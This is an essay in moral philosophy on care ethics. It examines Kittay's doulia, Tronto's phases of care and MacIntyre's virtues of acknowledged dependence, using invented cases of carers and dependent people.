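Kittay names this support after the doula, who in some traditions looks after a woman who has just given birth. The doula takes over other tasks so that the mother can care for the infant herself, whereas a hired baby nurse takes over the infant's care. Kittay extends the idea to society and calls it doulia, from a Greek word for service. Everyone has needed care to survive and thrive, so everyone should help provide conditions in which others, including carers, can get the care they need.

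This is still a kind of reciprocity, though the giver receives support from someone other than the person she helped. Kittay puts it in everyday terms as "What goes round comes round." She finds a precedent in Rawls, who says that each generation should save for the next as it would have wanted the previous one to save for it. Future people can't return the benefit to those who saved, and nobody thinks this makes the saving unfair. Likewise, a mother's care passes down to her grandchildren, while the support she needs in the meantime should come from society.

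For Kittay, carers' own needs are a reason to support them, so doulia isn't charity towards carers for the sake of their charges. She describes upper-class American reformers in the early twentieth century who campaigned for mothers' pensions and then inspected the mothers' housekeeping, feeding habits and sex lives. The reformers were concerned for the child and treated the mother as a means of helping it. This resembles the difficulty with Noddings's tired daughter, who may rest because rest will help her care for her father.

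Public money usually brings public supervision, however, and an employer who pays for work can generally say how it should be done. Kittay answers that care has three parties, where an ordinary sale has two. The carer works for the charge and is accountable to the charge for doing it well. The state pays only because the charge can't. It must make sure that the charge is safe and that the carer gets her pay, but paying her gives it no additional right to run her household. This is a good answer in principle, but a baby can't hold anyone to account, so in practice some official will have to judge whether the care is good enough. Kittay's answer therefore depends on restraint from the same kind of official who used to inspect the kitchens.

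### One household

An invented example shows what doulia might require. Anna earns $25 an hour as a bookkeeper, and her husband Tom earns $45,000 a year. Her mother, Ruth, has a stroke and moves in with them. Ruth needs about 50 hours of help and supervision a week, so Anna cuts her paid work from 40 hours to 15.

| | Before the stroke | After the stroke |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's paid hours a week | 40 | 15 |
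| Anna's hours of care a week | 0 | 50 |
| Anna's yearly wages | $52,000 | $19,500 |
| Tom's yearly wages | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| Household income | $97,000 | $64,500 |

Anna now works 65 hours a week and earns $32,500 a year less. If she and Tom separated, she would have $19,500 to support herself and Ruth, so she has a strong reason to put up with whatever Tom does. Ruth's dependency is inevitable, and Anna's is derivative.

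Ruth owes Anna no payment. Kittay says the wider society must provide the return for such work, and she imagines a public payment that a son or daughter could keep or use to hire someone else. She doesn't set a rate. If the state replaced lost wages, Anna would get $32,500, while a cleaner who gave up the same hours at $12 an hour would get $15,600 for the same care. If the state instead paid for all 2,600 hours of care a year at a care worker's wage of, say, $18 an hour, both women would get $46,800. Kittay compares her scheme to unemployment insurance, which is usually based on past wages. But her claim that care is a contribution fits the flat rate better, because caring for Ruth is worth the same whoever does it.

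Kittay says that dependency workers like Anna should also have health cover, holidays, a way out of the job and retraining when it ends. If Anna took four weeks off, someone else would have to look after Ruth for 200 hours, which would cost $3,600 at $18 an hour. Paying the replacement much less would break the principle, since Anna's rest would then come at another carer's expense. Ruth may live for ten years, and Anna would need help to return to bookkeeping afterwards.

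People close to the caregiver owe some of the debt too. Kittay wants men to actually share dependency work, and would have schools teach it to boys. If Tom and Anna's brother each took on five hours of this work a week, Anna's week would fall from 65 hours to 55, at no cost to the state.

Universal payments would have taxpayers help a family with $64,500 a year even though others have far less. Kittay still prefers them because people don't look down on those who receive them and voters defend them when money is short. She acknowledges the criticism that such schemes do most for those who need them least, and says that their design should start from the needs of the worst-off. Anna's case also shows why household income is a poor test of need, since most of the money is Tom's and doulia is meant to free her from relying on his goodwill.

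A national scheme might still leave out the many carers in rich countries who are migrants and have left their own children with relatives or with still poorer women. Kittay later concluded that a country couldn't consistently guarantee care to its own citizens while relying on carers who had no such guarantee, and that justice for carers had to extend across borders.

### Tronto's four phases

Even well-funded care can go wrong at several points. Tronto divides care into four phases, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the quality each requires. Ruth's stroke can illustrate them.

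Somebody must first notice that Ruth can no longer manage alone. Tronto calls this "caring about", and it takes attentiveness. She means something more definite by the phrase than Noddings did, since the carer has to recognise an actual need. The next step, "taking care of", requires responsibility. A person or an institution accepts that the need is theirs to deal with and arranges a response. A hospital that discharges Ruth with a leaflet and assumes her family will cope has noticed her need but has not taken responsibility for it.

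"Care-giving" is the hands-on work, and it requires competence. Anna may love her mother and still hurt both of them if nobody has shown her how to lift someone out of a bath. If competence is a moral quality, good intentions aren't enough, and those who assign care are responsible for it as well as those who give it. If a health service sends Anna home without training, the service is partly at fault for a fall.

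The last phase is care-receiving, which calls for responsiveness. The carer has to find out how things look to Ruth, not just imagine how she would feel in Ruth's place. Ruth might be clean and well fed but furious that nobody asks her before putting her to bed at seven. The carer also has to remember that a person who needs help is easy to abuse.

In a family, one person may go through all four phases in a minute, so the scheme adds little there. It is more useful for institutions, where the official who accepts responsibility may never meet the person who gives the care. Tronto points out that women and minorities tend to do the hands-on work, which benefits people better off than themselves. For example, a minister can take credit for care of the elderly that underpaid staff provide.

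Tronto's phases also help answer Held's complaint that Tronto's definition of care is broad enough to include building houses. A builder can be attentive, responsible and competent, but he doesn't usually have to worry that his customer is too dependent on him to object.

### What Sesha gives

Kittay's daughter Sesha will never earn a wage, vote or look after anyone, which makes her a hard case for any theory of fair exchange. Kittay still holds that Sesha reciprocates, through the joy and affection she gives to the people around her.

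In *Love's Labor*, Kittay describes caring for her daughter Sesha as "distributed" mothering, because paid carers shared the work with her for years. Kittay says she learned to value care from Sesha and these carers together. Bathing and dressing an adult can be unpleasant for both people, but she thinks affection can make it an occasion for trust that gratifies them both. On this view, Sesha's responses contribute to the relationship, and a philosopher who counts only wages and services will miss that contribution.

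The claim is believable about Sesha, who by her mother's account has a lovely disposition. But it would be risky to rely on it, because another person with the same disabilities may be withdrawn or violent, and her carers may get no joy from her. She needs care just as much, and her carers probably need more support. Affection also doesn't replace wages, though employers have long told badly paid nurses and nursery staff that the work is its own reward.

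Doulia avoids the problem because it doesn't make support depend on what the charge gives. Anna would be owed the same help whether Ruth were charming or impossible. Sesha's joy is evidence that dependent people can give as well as receive, but Kittay bases the case for caring for them on the fact that everyone is some mother's child.

### Does care add anything to liberal justice?

A liberal might agree with nearly all of this and wonder why it requires a new theory. Patheos' *For Mother's Day* defends Rawls this way, drawing on the feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin. Choosers who don't know who they will be must consider every position in society as if it might be their own, which comes close to caring about everyone. Rawls also says that children acquire a sense of justice through their parents' love. If his theory already contains so much care, Kittay doesn't need to add a sixth primary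 good and a third principle.

Schiltz shows how far an ordinary liberal could go in practice. Governments could subsidise people who stay at home with dependents, and employers could make it easy for them to leave work. This would preserve formal equality, because men and women without such duties would be treated identically. Carers would be compensated for their different circumstances, so Anna would have her $32,500.

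Schiltz explains that the theorists of dependency also want workplaces to change, so that people with children or sick parents can stay in them without falling behind. That means treating workers differently according to the needs of other people, and the theorists doubt that a rule of treating like cases alike can justify this. A liberal could reply that fair equality of opportunity already justifies it, because if employers designed the normal working week for people with a wife at home, carers never had a fair chance.

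Care ethicists object that Rawls relies on loving parents to produce just citizens but doesn't ask who does the caring, for how many hours, and what they give up to do it. Kittay wants society to be required to provide the care that Rawls assumes. Okin's point about the choosers in Rawls's original position helps only if they might turn out to be dependents or carers, and Rawls's conception of citizens as fully cooperating members of society excludes dependents such as Kittay's daughter, Sesha.

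*Dependency in Justice* (2010) takes a middle position. It concludes that Rawls's theory can absorb some of Kittay's revisions in modified form and would then support much dependency work. It also concludes that her other revisions are incompatible with the theory and would still not include people who are utterly dependent. If that is right, liberals can do a good deal for Anna without becoming care ethicists. Ruth, who once worked and paid taxes, fits Rawls's theory fairly easily as someone late in a life of social cooperation. Sesha remains outside it, so Kittay's theory has to explain what gives her an equal claim.

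Held would add that a society can distribute resources fairly and still treat people coldly, as a grudging welfare office does. She also thinks care helps with questions that theories of fair shares don't settle, such as whether child care and health care should be left to the market at all. Many liberals have views about those questions too. Held and her allies can accept that liberals might reach the same answers, because their argument only requires that other theories neglected the questions. Liberal philosophers said little about who looks after babies until people like Kittay asked them.

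## What are MacIntyre's virtues of acknowledged dependence?

Public money could pay someone to look after Ruth following her stroke, but it couldn't make that person patient or make Ruth willing to accept help. Both depend on character, which is MacIntyre's subject in *Dependent Rational Animals*. He argues that to live well, people need virtues that enable them to think and act for themselves, as well as the virtues of acknowledged dependence, which enable them to give and receive help well and to admit how much of it they need.

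### From dolphins to reasons

MacIntyre begins the book by revising his earlier view. In *After Virtue*, he had tried to explain the virtues through shared activities such as farming and chess, without relying on biology. *Still Waiting for Benedict*, a First Things review of the later book, quotes his admission that this was an error. He now thinks that to know what is good for a creature, one must know what kind of animal it is and what can harm it.

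MacIntyre uses dolphins as his main counterexample to the view, held by many philosophers, that a creature without language can't have reasons for what it does. He says that someone does a thing for a reason if she judges that it will bring about a certain result, and would not do it if she judged otherwise, unless it also served another of her aims. A dolphin that helps to herd a shoal of fish and gives up when the fish escape seems to pass this test. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that MacIntyre credits dolphins and gorillas with speech as well as reasoning, but his argument requires only reasoning, and is more striking if dolphins have reasons without words.

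Dolphins and babies can't ask whether their reasons are good, which MacIntyre thinks requires language. But a baby who reaches for a toy has a reason in the same sense that a dolphin does, and adult reasoning grows out of such beginnings. MacIntyre bases his view that people are entirely animal on this continuity.

A sceptic could say that a complicated habit would pass the test as easily as a judgement. But the rest of the book depends less on dolphins than on infants, who certainly learn to reason and are poor at it at first.

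### Learning to think for oneself

MacIntyre calls the adult who emerges from this process an independent practical reasoner. Such a person can judge her own desires and reasons and answer for them to others. She must be able to stand back from what she wants at the moment and imagine several realistic futures. A seven-year-old girl who wants to give up swimming because the water is cold has to learn that wanting to stop isn't yet a good reason to stop. She also has to imagine next summer at the beach, both if she can swim and if she can't.

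Children can't learn this alone. At first they do what pleases the adults around them, and MacIntyre thinks a good parent leads them past this stage, so that they try to do what is good whether or not it pleases anyone. The parent has to want a child who can disagree with her. The girl in Noddings's example who watches her teacher's face instead of the coloured rods is still at the first stage.

MacIntyre writes mainly about mothers here and, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, never explains why. His argument works equally well for fathers.

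Adults still need other people to help them reason honestly. A man may tell himself that he works late for his family's sake, and believe it until a friend asks when he last had dinner with them. To answer, he has to examine his motives and describe them in a way that makes sense to somebody else. MacIntyre's independent reasoner therefore still relies on friends for part of her ability to reason independently.

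None of this help could come from a bargain, because a baby has nothing to offer and nobody knows what sort of adult she will be. A parent who gave care only as an investment would have grounds to stop whenever the prospects got worse. The child therefore grows up in debt to people who set no terms, and even her ability to understand the debt came from them. She can't give them the same help in return, since they already know how to think, and they may die without ever needing her.

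### Networks of giving and receiving

MacIntyre responds to this difficulty by arguing that people should pass the help on to whoever needs it. He calls communities where people do this networks of giving and receiving. In his account of membership, quoted in First Things, what members have to give may be out of all proportion to what they have received, and the people they give to may never give them anything. How much they must give depends largely, though not wholly, on how much those people need.

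An invented life shows how this works. Elen's parents look after her until she leaves home, and both die suddenly in their sixties. A retired teacher spends two hours a week for three years helping her to read. Elen raises a son. In her forties she spends ten hours a week for four years with Mrs Hale, a neighbour with dementia who has never done anything for her. At eighty Elen has a stroke, and she needs thirty hours of help a week until she dies six years later. Her son provides ten of these hours, and neighbours, most of whom never met Mrs Hale, provide the other twenty.

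| | Hours given to Elen | Hours given by Elen |
|---|---|---|
| Her parents | 25,000 | 100 |
| The teacher | 300 | 0 |
| Her son | 3,120 | 25,000 |
| Mrs Hale | 0 | 2,080 |
| Neighbours in her old age | 6,240 | 0 |
| Total | 34,660 | 27,180 |

The hours given and received don't match in any row or in the totals. Elen dies having received about 7,500 hours more than she gave. If the stroke had killed her at once, she would have given about 1,900 hours more than she received. The final balance depends on how she happened to die and doesn't measure how generous she was. This is a good reason for people in the network not to keep such a table, and MacIntyre thinks people in a good network don't keep one.

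Mrs Hale needed ten hours of help a week because of her condition. She hadn't earned them, and Elen didn't choose the figure. If Mrs Hale had needed fifty hours, Elen could not have provided them while bringing up a child, and other neighbours would have had to help. MacIntyre says need only partly determines the amount, but he gives no rule for the rest. A network with too few members could easily exhaust one of them, which Kittay's doulia is meant to prevent.

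MacIntyre calls these relationships "constitutive means" to a good life because they are part of the life they help to bring about. A taxi could replace the bus that takes someone to a concert, but replacing the violins would change the concert itself. Similarly, Elen would not have the same life if she bought all her help from an agency.

*Vulnerability, Virtue, and Flourishing in the Rarámuri-pagótuame* (Galindo Cruz and Montoya Camacho, 2026) describes a real network of this kind among the Rarámuri, an indigenous people in the mountains of north-western Mexico. By a custom called *kórima*, people share food and shelter with those who have none. Enrique Mireles, a Jesuit missionary who lives there, told one of the researchers in an interview that a person who shares knows he will be in need himself some day, and that other Rarámuri, not the ones he helped, will then help him.

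This sounds rather like insurance, which pays only people who bought a policy. But Mireles also gives a second reason, that a hungry person has a right to food as a human being. One missionary's explanation can't establish which reason moves most Rarámuri to share, and many of them probably have both.

### Just generosity

MacIntyre finds that neither "justice" nor "generosity" names the virtue that sustains such a network, because a person can have either quality without the other. A man who pays all his debts but never visits anyone can be just without being generous, while one who buys drinks for others with the money for his daughter's school shoes can be generous without being just.

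MacIntyre finds a better word, *wancantognaka*, in the language of the Lakota, a Native American people of the Great Plains. He learned it from an article by Lydia Whirlwind Soldier, a Lakota educator. It names the virtue of people who recognise their responsibilities to their family, their wider kin and their tribe, and who express this by giving without calculating the return, often in ceremonies of thanksgiving or remembrance. Each person owes this generosity to others who also owe it to her. MacIntyre calls the virtue "just generosity" in English, because it means giving what one owes, but freely and with affection.

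Bernacchio (2018), in *Networks of Giving and Receiving in an Organizational Context*, uses Aquinas to explain how a gift can be owed. Aquinas connects generosity with what he calls a "moral due". No court could make Elen sit with Mrs Hale on a Tuesday afternoon, the way it could make her pay for a broken window, but Elen would still be failing Mrs Hale if she had the time and stayed at home.

The requirement of affection is harder to defend, because people can't decide to be fond of a neighbour the way they can decide to visit her. MacIntyre replies that feelings can be trained over many years, and that someone who helps only from duty has had an incomplete moral education. Noddings also refuses to rank duty above love, though she is kinder to people who have to fall back on duty. Mrs Hale is better off with a dutiful visitor than with none. MacIntyre could agree, and still say that she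 would notice the visitor's lack of affection.

People can give carefully even when they give without calculation. Galindo Cruz and Montoya Camacho include prudence and industriousness among MacIntyre's virtues of giving, because a person who neither earns nor saves will soon have nothing to give. Elen may work out how many hours she can spare without calculating what she will get in return.

### Misericordia

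Just generosity mostly concerns people with lasting ties to one another, while misericordia concerns anyone in urgent need. The Latin word means roughly "mercy" or "pity", without the condescension "pity" can suggest in English. For Aquinas, it is grief over another person's distress as if it were one's own. This grief becomes a virtue when reason guides it and it leads to action, so a passing rush of feeling is not enough.

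Suppose Elen is driving to her son's birthday party when she sees a cyclist lying in the road. Her son usually has a much stronger claim on her than a stranger. But Bernacchio explains that for MacIntyre, urgent need can be a stronger reason to act than even a family tie, so Elen should stop. By stopping, she also brings the cyclist into her network, which is how misericordia keeps a community open to outsiders.

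Aquinas treats misericordia as an effect of charity, which for him is a gift from God. MacIntyre says that misericordia is also a virtue independently of theology, and Church Life Journal quotes his remark that charity in this form is "recognizably at work in the secular world". An atheist, for example, can recognise what Elen did for the cyclist and why.

In *Caring*, Noddings argued that we are obliged to care only for people whose response can reach us. Misericordia has no such limit, since it extends even to an unconscious cyclist. But a famine is at least as urgent as a road accident, and there is nearly always a famine somewhere. In a later essay that Bernacchio quotes, MacIntyre says that these virtues require people "to be interrupted" in their own projects. This fits the case of the cyclist well, but it is less clear what the virtues require of Elen when she meets nobody in trouble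 and reads about a famine in the newspaper.

MacIntyre thinks the cyclist's need is reason enough for Elen to stop. According to First Things, he considers it a sign of defective virtue even to ask for a further reason, such as what she would gain by it. He also believes that people with these virtues live better lives, but that benefit need not be Elen's reason for stopping. Friendship is good for people too, but a man who keeps his friends only because studies link friendship with long life is a poor friend.

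Some people will still ask what they would gain from these virtues. MacIntyre's example is Nietzsche, who rid himself, as far as he could, of the commitments that dependence brings. First Things reports that MacIntyre has no argument that would persuade such a person on his own terms. MacIntyre can only point out that someone who gives up all these ties also loses the people he would need to reason with. This is a serious limitation in a moral theory, though most moral theories also have trouble answering Nietzsche.

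### Learning to receive

Ruth and Elen need virtues too when other people wash and dress them. MacIntyre names gratitude that isn't felt as a burden, courtesy towards a graceless giver, and forbearance towards an inadequate giver.

Gratitude becomes a burden when people think of the help they receive as a loan. Elen could spend her last six years apologising to her neighbours and trying to repay them. That would tire everyone and misrepresent the relationship, since they never lent her anything. It is easier to be grateful without feeling crushed if one has always known that people depend on help they can't return.

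The other two virtues are courtesy towards people who give care gracelessly and forbearance towards those who give it inadequately. Elen shows courtesy when she thanks a neighbour who sighs and looks at her watch while making the bed. She shows forbearance by not complaining too much about the bad soup that another, kinder neighbour cooks. These virtues have limits. A neighbour who forgets Elen's medicine endangers her, and keeping quiet about it would be a mistake. MacIntyre wants people to be truthful about dependence, which should include being truthful about poor care.

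### The man who is ashamed of favours

MacIntyre holds Aristotle partly responsible for the idea that virtue lies in giving and not in receiving. The *Nicomachean Ethics* describes the magnanimous, or great-souled, man, who is worthy of great honours and knows it. He likes to confer benefits but is ashamed to receive them, because giving belongs to a superior and receiving to an inferior. MacIntyre thinks such a man suffers from an illusion of self-sufficiency. He has received as much as anyone else, but he keeps his good opinion of himself by not thinking about it.

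Some scholars defend Aristotle. DeYoung (2004), in *Aquinas's Virtues of Acknowledged Dependence*, points out that Aristotle's great-souled man needs a good upbringing, a city with good laws and friends of good character, and doesn't pretend otherwise. Galindo Cruz and Montoya Camacho add that Aristotle describes two kinds of magnanimity: the touchy pride of heroes such as Achilles and Ajax, and the calmer disposition of people who care more about virtue than honour.

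These points show that Aristotle knew people depend on one another, but they don't remove the shame. A man may gladly admit that he owes a great deal to Athens and still be mortified when his neighbour lends him a cloak. Elen has to live with the second kind of debt every day. DeYoung herself calls the great-souled man patronising and says that he values his excellence partly because it puts him above other people.

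DeYoung is more interested in a vice at the opposite extreme, which Aristotle and Aquinas call pusillanimity, or smallness of soul. A new graduate student, for instance, may be so sure of her inadequacy that she never speaks in class. She doesn't ask for help, because asking would prove to everyone that she needs it. She therefore goes without help, as does the great-souled man, who thinks it is beneath him. If DeYoung is right, MacIntyre's virtues of receiving are as useful to timid people as to proud ones.

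Aquinas kept magnanimity as a virtue but changed what it means. For him, the magnanimous person attempts great things because she trusts in God's help, and she gives God the credit. He supports this with Aristotle's remark that what we can do through our friends is in a sense within our own power. MacIntyre needs the same idea without the theology. People who know how much help they have had can still be ambitious, perhaps even more ambitious, because they don't expect to manage alone.

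### Speaking for someone who cannot speak

Suppose Elen's stroke has taken away her speech. MacIntyre says that caring for someone in this condition has two parts. The first is physical care, which he describes in a passage that Upcarta reposts as the "immensely fatiguing business of bedpans and vomit and changing sheets". The second is the work of a proxy, whom MacIntyre calls a "second self" and who speaks for Elen as she would have spoken for herself.

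A proxy needs more than medical knowledge and a sympathetic nature to speak for a disabled person. If a doctor proposes moving Elen to a nursing home inland, where the staff are better trained, her proxy has to know whether she would accept worse nursing to stay within sight of the harbour. A stranger could only guess, but a friend of forty years might remember what she argued, and why, when her aunt faced the same choice. The friends who have questioned Elen's reasons all her life are best prepared to speak for her. MacIntyre concludes that the relationship between a proxy and a disabled person generally has to grow out of an earlier friendship.

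The Dispatch's *Who Can Speak for the Silent?* (2025) contrasts this with how health planners have often estimated the severity of a disability, by asking people without it how much worse life with it would be. Their answers differ sharply from those of people who live with it. One defence of leaving disabled people out was that they overrate their own quality of life. Planners who compare diseases across a whole country can't befriend every patient, so they need some kind of average. But MacIntyre's point about proxies gives them a reason to ask people who know the condition from experience.

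His account fits some people better than others. He describes a proxy as saying what the person would have said "had she or he still been able to speak", and Kittay's daughter Sesha never could. Her proxy has to rely on years of noticing what pleases and distresses her. A friend can also be wrong about what Elen wants, or confuse it with what he would want himself, and she can no longer correct him. Some people also outlive their friends. The Dispatch notes that more and more old people have no spouse or children, and advises making friends of different ages early in life.

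### Between the family and the state

The proxy also has a political role. MacIntyre thinks everyone in a community should have a voice in deciding what justice requires, including what its members owe to people like Elen, so those who can't speak need a proxy to speak for them. He then has to explain what sort of community could hold such discussions.

MacIntyre thinks that families flourish only if the schools, workplaces and neighbourhoods around them do, and that a family is too small to supply everything its members need. Elen's parents, for example, didn't teach her to read, and her son could give her only a third of the care she needed.

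MacIntyre thinks the modern state is too large, and the wrong kind of institution, to be a community of people who know one another's needs and treat them as reasons to act. Its politics consists of bargaining between competing interests, and money strongly influences who wins. Citizens don't reason together about how to live, because most of them will never meet. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his complaint that the state acts partly like "a giant, monopolistic utility company" and partly like a sacred guardian for which people should be ready to die. MacIntyre does grant that the state provides some necessary public goods.

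That leaves local communities, which are larger than a family and much smaller than a state. MacIntyre thinks they should have only small inequalities of wealth, so that neither the rich nor the poor live apart from common life. They would have markets but need some protection from outside economic forces, and they wouldn't try to promote growth. He believes that markets depend on ties between people who help one another without calculating what they'll get in return, and that markets often damage those ties.

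The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the economists' reply that a society without growth leaves its poor people poor. The example of the Rarámuri offers some support for both sides. They share what they have, but Galindo Cruz and Montoya Camacho acknowledge that keeping their way of life has meant great material poverty for the Rarámuri.

MacIntyre may also be too hard on the state. Someone who votes for higher taxes so that strangers can have home nurses is giving in response to need, to people who will probably never give her anything. That looks much like the virtue of just generosity, practiced at a distance. MacIntyre could reply, correctly, that she doesn't know what those strangers need and can't be a friend to any of them, but they would still receive nursing care.

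### Business friends in New York

MacIntyre's virtues would be of little use to most people if these networks could exist only in villages. Bernacchio looks for such networks in New York's garment trade, drawing on research that the sociologist Brian Uzzi published in 1997. Uzzi interviewed chief executives and staff at 23 firms that made women's dresses, and watched them work.

The people Uzzi interviewed distinguished two kinds of business relationship. In "market relationships", which Uzzi calls arm's-length ties, the firms discussed money and kept to the letter of the contract. In "close or special relationships", which he calls embedded ties, they became what one executive called "business friends". One contractor discovered that the colour of a dye affected how much a fabric stretched, so he cut the dresses to a different size for each colour. If he had cut them all the same, the manufacturer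 would have borne the loss, and nobody could have held the contractor responsible. The contractor and the manufacturer both said that this kind of help occurred only between firms with close ties.

The most telling case is that of a manufacturer who was about to move production to Asia. He had good reason to keep the move secret, because contractors who knew they were losing his business might send him poor work in the meantime. Standard game theory predicts that people stop cooperating once they know the game is about to end. But he went in person to tell the contractors he was close to, so they could prepare. One of them said he had responded to the visit with high-quality goods.

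Bernacchio sees the virtue of just generosity here, and the case does show people doing more than their contract or immediate interest required. But the manufacturer didn't warn the contractors with whom he had only market relationships. They stood to lose his business too, and their need for a warning may have been just as great. In MacIntyre's networks, need is supposed to determine who gets help. The contractor's repayment also went directly to the man who had helped him. This looks more like friendship between people who are useful to each other than like Elen's afternoons with Mrs Hale.

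The evidence has other weaknesses. Uzzi wasn't studying virtue, and people tend to describe their own business dealings flatteringly. Bernacchio points out that the market rewarded good behaviour in this case, so the case doesn't show what would happen if a manager ordered people to compete harder. His study makes it plausible that uncalculated help can survive inside a competitive industry, but it doesn't show that such help reaches people who have nothing to offer the industry.

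### The charge of nostalgia

Critics often accuse MacIntyre of longing for a lost world of small communities that may never have been as good as he supposes. His admiration for the ancient Greek city-state encourages this suspicion, because it depended on slaves and kept women out of politics. Some of his sympathisers encourage it too. In *Alasdair MacIntyre's Critique of Liberalism*, Gorelangton (2019) defends MacIntyre and describes him as urging people to retreat into local communities and wait there for liberalism to collapse.

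The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers part of the charge by noting that MacIntyre doesn't want to bring back the Greek city and doesn't think anyone could. He rejects its slavery, its treatment of women and its exclusion of outsiders, and wants to keep only the practice of reasoning together about a common good. It is unclear whether that practice can be separated from the injustices, and Held's remark that nearly all traditional communities are patriarchal gives some reason for doubt.

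MacIntyre's examples in *Dependent Rational Animals* are also more recent than the charge suggests. They include fishing communities in New England, mining communities in Wales and farming cooperatives in Donegal. Church Life Journal quotes his observation that people "move in and out of communities", and they may belong to several networks at once. For example, Elen could have moved to the harbour town at thirty and still helped Mrs Hale.

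In *Realism, Democratic Accountability, and Neo-Aristotelianism*, Bernacchio (2021) presents MacIntyre as a political realist. On this reading, local groups engage with powerful institutions rather than withdraw from them, because they need the resources those institutions control. They therefore have a reason to organise and hold the institutions to account when institutional decisions damage the work that people are doing together.

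Breen (2002), in *Alasdair MacIntyre and the Hope for a Politics of Virtuous Acknowledged Dependence*, also finds MacIntyre neither nostalgic nor unthinkingly conservative, but argues that his hostility to liberal institutions leads him to divide the state too sharply from the community. Breen thinks MacIntyre must moderate his view of the state, civil liberty and the distribution of wealth to avoid "a despairing purism".

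This criticism is more damaging than the charge of nostalgia, because even a very good local community needs things that only a larger body can provide. Elen's neighbours can sit with her for twenty hours a week, but they can't run a stroke unit or train its doctors. If neighbours neglect or mistreat someone, she may also need a court that is independent of them. MacIntyre can accept all this as a necessity. But a state that does these things well needs citizens who care whether people they will never meet get proper treatment, and he says little about how they would learn to care.

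## Why should anyone care for those who can give nothing back?

Kittay, Noddings and MacIntyre all think people should look after someone who will never repay them, but they give different reasons. Some of their reasons concern the carer, for example that other people once looked after her, and others concern the person in need. The difference matters because a reason based on the carer's past or future does not apply to a carer whose past and future are different.

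In an invented case, Joseph is thirty, can't speak or feed himself, and gives no sign of knowing who is in the room. His mother, who looked after him alone, died this morning, and nobody else knows. Vera, like the men Hobbes imagined, sprang up from the earth already grown. She will never fall ill or grow old, and she belongs to no family, town or country. Walking past the house, she sees Joseph through the window, with food on a table he can't reach. Feeding him would take her an hour. An argument for caring passes the test if its premises stay true when the carer is Vera and give her a reason to go in.

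Kittay would object that no such person as Vera exists. University of Waterloo's *Kittay's critique of Rawls* quotes her remark that the independent individual is "always a fictive creation" of men privileged enough to leave dependents to others. She is right about real people, and an argument that fails the test can still be a good one for them, since they all began as infants. But Vera is useful for finding out what each argument depends on, and some real people come close to her. A healthy tourist of twenty-five, for example, remembers nothing of her infancy and has no ties to the town where Joseph lives.

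### MacIntyre's four reasons

Poore (2014), in *Why Care for the Severely Disabled?*, argues that MacIntyre has a particular difficulty with people like Joseph. His communities form around shared practices, and severely disabled people don't naturally belong to communities of that kind. MacIntyre therefore has to give reasons for including them. Araújo (2022), in *Reconhecimento moral e jurídico de pessoas com deficiência na ética do cuidado*, sets out the four that Poore finds in his book:

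1. I should give care because I received it when I needed it.
2. I should give care because this dependent person could be me.
3. I should give care because it is a chance to learn and to improve my own virtues.
4. I should give care because it is my social role.

Poore finds three of these inadequate and the other promising but incomplete. Poore thinks a better answer would go further in the direction MacIntyre took between *After Virtue* and *Dependent Rational Animals*, and illustrates this answer with the work of Wendell Berry, an American farmer and writer whom MacIntyre admires.

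The argument from past care has two premises. Other people cared for me when I was helpless, and anyone who has received such care owes it to those who need it now. The second premise is doubtful because a debt to my mother is not obviously a debt to Joseph. In MacIntyre's networks of giving and receiving, I can owe care to someone other than the person who cared for me, but only to another member, and whether Joseph is a member is the question at issue. The argument also seems to make the size of the debt depend on how much care a person received. A man who grew up in a cold, understaffed orphanage received much less than most people, so he would seem to owe less, even though Joseph is just as hungry when that man is at the door.

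Vera received no care, so she owes none. A defender could say that she walks on roads other people built and speaks a language they made. She may well owe something for that, but it is hard to see why that debt would require her to feed a stranger who built no roads.

The argument from social roles covers nurses, teachers and above all parents. Araújo reports that MacIntyre treats the parents of severely disabled children as the model for all parents, and objects that this hands back to private families a responsibility he wanted communities to share. Joseph's case supports her objection, because once his mother is dead, nobody has the role just when he most needs someone to do the work. MacIntyre could widen the idea of a role, since he says in *Dependent Rational Animals* that a good person benefits others simply as a human being as well as in roles such as shepherd or nurse. But a "role"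 that every human being has is just a new name for the duty to help. It is also unclear whether Vera, who has had so little of a human life, would have this role.

The chance to learn is a poor reason for Vera to care for Joseph. She could learn patience by taking up the piano instead, and if she has nothing left to learn, it gives her no reason to feed him. Araújo cites the theologian Shane Clifton, who complains that MacIntyre writes for carers and leaves severely disabled people with little to contribute except lessons for others.

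### "This could have been me"

The last of the four reasons is the most familiar and the hardest to interpret, because the words used to state it can express a prediction, a hypothetical or a remark about luck.

Taken as a prediction, they mean that I may yet become as helpless as Joseph. Church Life Journal's *MacIntyre's Philosophy of Mercy's Clandestine Work in a Secular World* explains MacIntyre's view that we are all "actually or potentially disabled". If I may need such care one day, I have a reason to support a general practice of giving it. This is a good argument for paying into a health service, but a weaker one for feeding Joseph this morning when nobody would know that I had walked past. It also gives people less reason to help if they are unlikely to need care or are rich enough to hire private nurses.

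The prediction may not even cover Joseph. If his impairment dates from before birth, no adult can acquire it, so self-interested adults could insure one another against strokes and car crashes and leave him out. *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* finds a similar gap in arguments that society owes people compensation in proportion to their natural disadvantages. On that principle, people with the most severe impairments should get the most, but the usual arguments for it may not apply to those who have lacked self-consciousness from birth and hardly respond to anything around them.

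Applied to the past, the thought is that I might have been like Joseph from the start. That is true if his brain was short of oxygen during birth, because the same accident could have happened to me. It is less clear if his condition is genetic and dates from conception, because philosophers disagree about whether a child with a different genetic beginning would have been me. Suppose two men need lunch, one with each history. Nobody would try to settle that disagreement before feeding the second man, so the duty to feed him can't depend on the answer. Most people also think they should free a dog from a trap, although they could never have been a dog.

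The remark about luck is better. Neither Joseph nor I did anything to deserve our condition. MacIntyre seems to have something like this in mind, because he generally leaves out misfortunes that people bring on themselves by deliberate wrongdoing. Vera also did nothing to earn her health, so she can't excuse herself by saying that she deserves her strength or that Joseph's weakness is his fault.

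But removing an excuse for not helping doesn't establish a duty to help. Some people are lucky enough to have better singing voices than others, and they owe the rest of us nothing for it. Luck matters in Joseph's case because he will starve, so the main reason to help him is his need.

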